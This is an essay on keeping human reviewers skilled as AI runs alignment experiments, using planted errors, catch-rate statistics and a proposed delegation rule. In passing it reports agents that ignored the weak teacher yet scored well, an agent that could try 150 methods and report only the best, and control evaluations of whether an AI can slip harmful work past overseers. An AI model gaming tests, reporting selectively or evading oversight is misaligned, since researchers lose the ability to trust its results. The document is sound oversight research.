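Planted errors can raise the catch rate as well as measure it. Wolfe's group tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, including slower responses and searching in pairs, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also led to more false alarms.

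Becker and colleagues scattered the extra targets through the task instead. In one experiment, students searched for a letter T among Ls. They found more of the rare Ts when the researchers had added 50 known ones, and false alarms did not rise. In another, students searched for both Ts and Os. When every planted target was the same letter, they got better at finding only that letter. Planted targets also helped when students got no feedback on them, which suggests that the targets worked mainly by making people expect that kind of target.

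If a team plants only sign errors in experiments, its reviewers may get better only at finding sign errors. The team should plant many kinds of error and tell reviewers which ones they missed. Planting errors may also be no better than adding a second reviewer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found in an experiment that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

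### Planting errors in research

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. Litvak worked with Claude and began with a list of 62 types of error, from wrong statistics to overstated conclusions. AI models found nearly all of the first set, so Litvak made the errors subtler, often by deleting information a reader would need, such as how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

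The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the final 100 errors, and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence. The write-up of an AI-run alignment experiment could have a similar gap if it did not mention that an agent had tried 150 methods and reported the best.

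The results support using several different AI reviewers for routine checks, which would leave people more time for other problems. They don't show that people are better at spotting omissions, because Litvak tested no human reviewers. The study also didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors but made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked how many of the other comments were right. Litvak ran the tests between March and June, and newer models may do better.

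A team that wants to test its reviewers with planted flaws can learn from problems in earlier work. Litvak did not check all 100 errors by hand, so some may not be real. Someone who didn't plant the flaws should confirm each one before the team scores its reviewers. *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) suggests pairing each flawed case with a version that is known to be sound and differs in only one fact. In a small chemistry trial, ChatGPT initially noticed three of five planted flaws but also raised speculative doubts about the sound version. In one case, it eventually recognised a units mistake but kept the wrong conclusion that followed from it. A team should therefore score whether reviewers understand how an error affects the result, as well as whether they notice it.

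The hardest requirement is that planted errors resemble real ones. Gan and Gan propose flaws such as training data that leaks into the test set, an unsuitable statistical test or a reversed sign. But people who invent flaws will tend to choose mistakes that people make and miss the unexpected ones that AI agents make. A team could instead plant errors it has found in AI work, including those it uncovers by repeating experiments. In Anthropic's April experiment, for example, some agents ignored the weak teacher and still scored well, which would make a good case. Gan and Gan also suggest using the attacks that researchers already produce for "control evaluations", which test whether an AI system could get harmful work past its overseers. Even so, a reviewer's score doesn't measure their ability to catch flaws that nobody has thought of.

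### How many planted errors a team needs

Suppose a team wants to notice a fall in its catch rate from 37% to 21%. That is about the difference Shi and colleagues found between people working alone and people who had read Claude's suggestions. The number of planted errors needed in each period is roughly

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the earlier and later catch rates. Setting z₁ to 1.96 means that a team whose catch rate had not changed would wrongly report a change 5% of the time. Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it would detect a real fall of this size four times out of five. Then

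n = 7.85 × (0.233 + 0.166) / 0.0256 ≈ 122.

A team of ten would need about 12 planted errors per person before the handover and 12 more afterwards. Detecting a smaller fall, from 37% to 30%, would take about 710 errors in each period, or 71 per person.

The test is also a poor measure of any one person's skill. Out of 12 errors, someone with a catch rate of 37% would find between four and five on average, and someone with a rate of 21% would find between two and three, a difference that luck could easily produce.

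The formula assumes that each planted error is an independent trial and that the two sets are equally difficult. If all ten people review the same 12 errors, one unusually hard error affects ten results, and the team would need more errors. The time reviewers get and the share of flawed cases must also be the same in both periods. Above all, the result matters only if the planted errors resemble the real ones.

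#### Counting false alarms

Reviewers could catch every planted error by rejecting everything, so the test needs sound experiments too. Gan and Gan use a standard measure from the psychology of detection,

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A team that catches 50% of errors and wrongly objects to 5% of sound experiments has a d′ of about 1.64. So does a team that catches 79% and wrongly objects to 20%. The second team is no better at telling good work from bad, only quicker to object. A team whose catch rate falls while its d′ stays the same has become more reluctant to object, as people do when targets are rare, and may not need retraining.

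Testing each person on 12 flawed and 12 sound experiments, at two hours per experiment, would take six working days. Two such tests a year would use about 5% of the team's time. Putting several errors in each experiment, as Litvak did with papers, would take less time, but reviewers would learn to expect them. Planting errors in everyday work avoids separate test days and shows what people catch when errors are rare. But if one experiment in 20 contained a planted error, each person would have to review 240 experiments to see 12. The team would also need a reliable way to remove each planted error afterwards, so that none ended up in a safety assessment.

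### A proposed rule for extending delegation

A team could use these tests to decide how much to delegate. The following rule is a proposal, and nobody has tried it:

1. Before handing a type of experiment to AI, test the reviewers on it without AI, and record their catch rate and false alarms.
2. Decide in advance how low the catch rate may go.
3. Delegate that type of experiment, and test the reviewers again every six months with new errors of similar difficulty.
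4. Hand over another type only if the unassisted catch rate has held.

The team needs to run its first skill test early, because it cannot measure its original skill after losing it. It should compare later members with the original group as well as with their own past scores. Otherwise it will overlook newcomers who never acquired the skill.

A team needs a strict standard for deciding that its catch rate has held. If a team of ten caught 37% of about 120 planted errors in each of two periods, its true catch rate could still have fallen by up to about 12 percentage points. A team that can't tolerate such a fall needs a larger test before it extends delegation. An outsider should choose the errors and score the test, since the team has an interest in passing.

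When the catch rate falls, the team should stop delegating more work to AI and look for the cause. It could give some reviewers more time to see if they catch more, or check whether reviewers have only become more reluctant to object. If reviewers have lost skill, the team should give some experiments back to people until the catch rate recovers. It should also recheck a sample of the AI results it has accepted since the last good test, and get outside reviewers for any decision that can't wait.

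Retraining takes time to have an effect, so a team needs to keep more skill than the minimum. In an example from Gan and Gan, people lose 10% of their capability in each period and new training starts to help after four. To stay above the required level until then, they must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, times that level. In Gan and Gan's simulation, requiring an organisation to catch at least half of errors whenever its checker failed raised its costs by about 15% with the strongest checker. The requirement added no cost with the two weaker checkers, because the organisation already kept enough skill.

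One objection is that the rule could hold back useful AI because of a human skill that no longer matters. If AI reviewers caught nearly every error, people's unassisted scores would be a poor reason to delegate less. Gan and Gan accept that an organisation may need little or no human reserve if it has a second, independent check or can safely postpone a decision. That is a good argument for relaxing the rule for work that benchmarks or proofs can verify. It is weaker when the team is testing whether the AI itself is trustworthy, since an AI reviewer may have the same faults.

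Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed planted errors could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining, but they warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to rate employees. Reviewers who are rated this way might concentrate on finding planted errors at the expense of real ones. Using the scores only for the group would reduce this risk, and the test is too small to rate individuals.

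### Whether to fund experienced researchers or beginners

Africa argued in March 2026 that the field should stop funding "implementation capacity", meaning people who mainly carry out well-specified experiments. He expected AI to do nearly all of that work within six to twelve months. He would instead fund senior researchers with good judgment and tools that help them get more done, because someone who chooses good questions achieves more as experiments get cheaper. He would still hire people who build those tools or are especially good at directing AI.

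His forecast for execution looks sound given Anthropic's August experiment, in which agents produced 1,601 methods. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun et al., 2026), a survey of research tools up to June 2026, also concluded that AI was much better at structured tasks than at scientific judgment. If that is still true, judgment is the scarce resource, and paying people to write code that an agent could write is a poor use of money.

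The objection is that today's senior researchers acquired their judgment partly by doing this work. *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) warns that automating the early stages of research removes the difficulties that build expertise, and could produce a generation that can operate the tools of science but can't question them. If every funder followed Africa's advice, the only experienced researchers would be those who had trained before the change, and nobody would be preparing to replace them.

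The two sides are partly talking about different periods. Africa was planning for about 18 months, which is probably too short for a beginner to become a good judge of research, while the objection concerns the years after that. How much the objection matters depends on how long people will need to judge alignment research. Africa mentions a suggestion, which he considered highly speculative, that AI might match people's research judgment by the end of 2026. If something like that happened soon, today's beginners would finish their training too late to be useful. If people need to judge such research for another decade, cutting off the supply of new judges would be a serious mistake.

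It also depends on whether people need to run experiments to develop judgment, which no study has settled. Until one does, funders could support a modest number of beginners and treat their experiments as training. That would cost much less than paying people to do all the field's experiments by hand, and would keep some people learning in case the need lasts. Africa's point would still apply to everyone else.

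### Cost, competition and current practice

Reserving half a day a week for unaided work and testing reviewers twice a year would take about 15% of a team's time, if repeated experiments counted towards the half-day. The team could lose a lot of output, because people may produce much less in an hour without AI than in an hour with it. Competitors who skipped these measures would get results sooner, and managers who reward output would discourage staff from practising. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing volume targets for people who oversee AI, and keeping oversight separate from anyone who benefits when the AI's work is approved.

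Some would say these measures are premature because the effects on skill are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine gives people pages to evaluate, while an agent takes actions and presents a plan for them to approve. The evidence from other professions is too mixed to settle this, which is a reason to start with the tests. A team that found no decline after a year could cut back on the other measures.

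Regulators could reduce the competitive disadvantage by requiring the same minimum from everyone, as they do for reactor operators. The European Union's AI Act requires people who oversee high-risk systems to be competent but, as Gan and Gan point out, it doesn't specify how they should stay competent once AI does the routine work.

Little is public about what alignment teams do now, and most of what is public concerns automating more of their work. Africa's notes describe Anthropic as trying to have AI do as much of everyone's job as possible. Staff also make videos of Claude carrying out tasks, to help people check its work. LASR, a London programme that trains newcomers in AI safety research, and the research organisation FAR.AI had early plans to automate their projects. These are brief second-hand remarks from March. A training programme that automates its projects could deprive participants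 of the practice they came for, unless it makes them do some of the work themselves.

Some Anthropic engineers told interviewers in 2025 that they sometimes worked without AI, which they did on their own initiative. The company's security team already plants malicious code changes to test new AI reviewers, and it could test its human reviewers on the same changes with little extra work.
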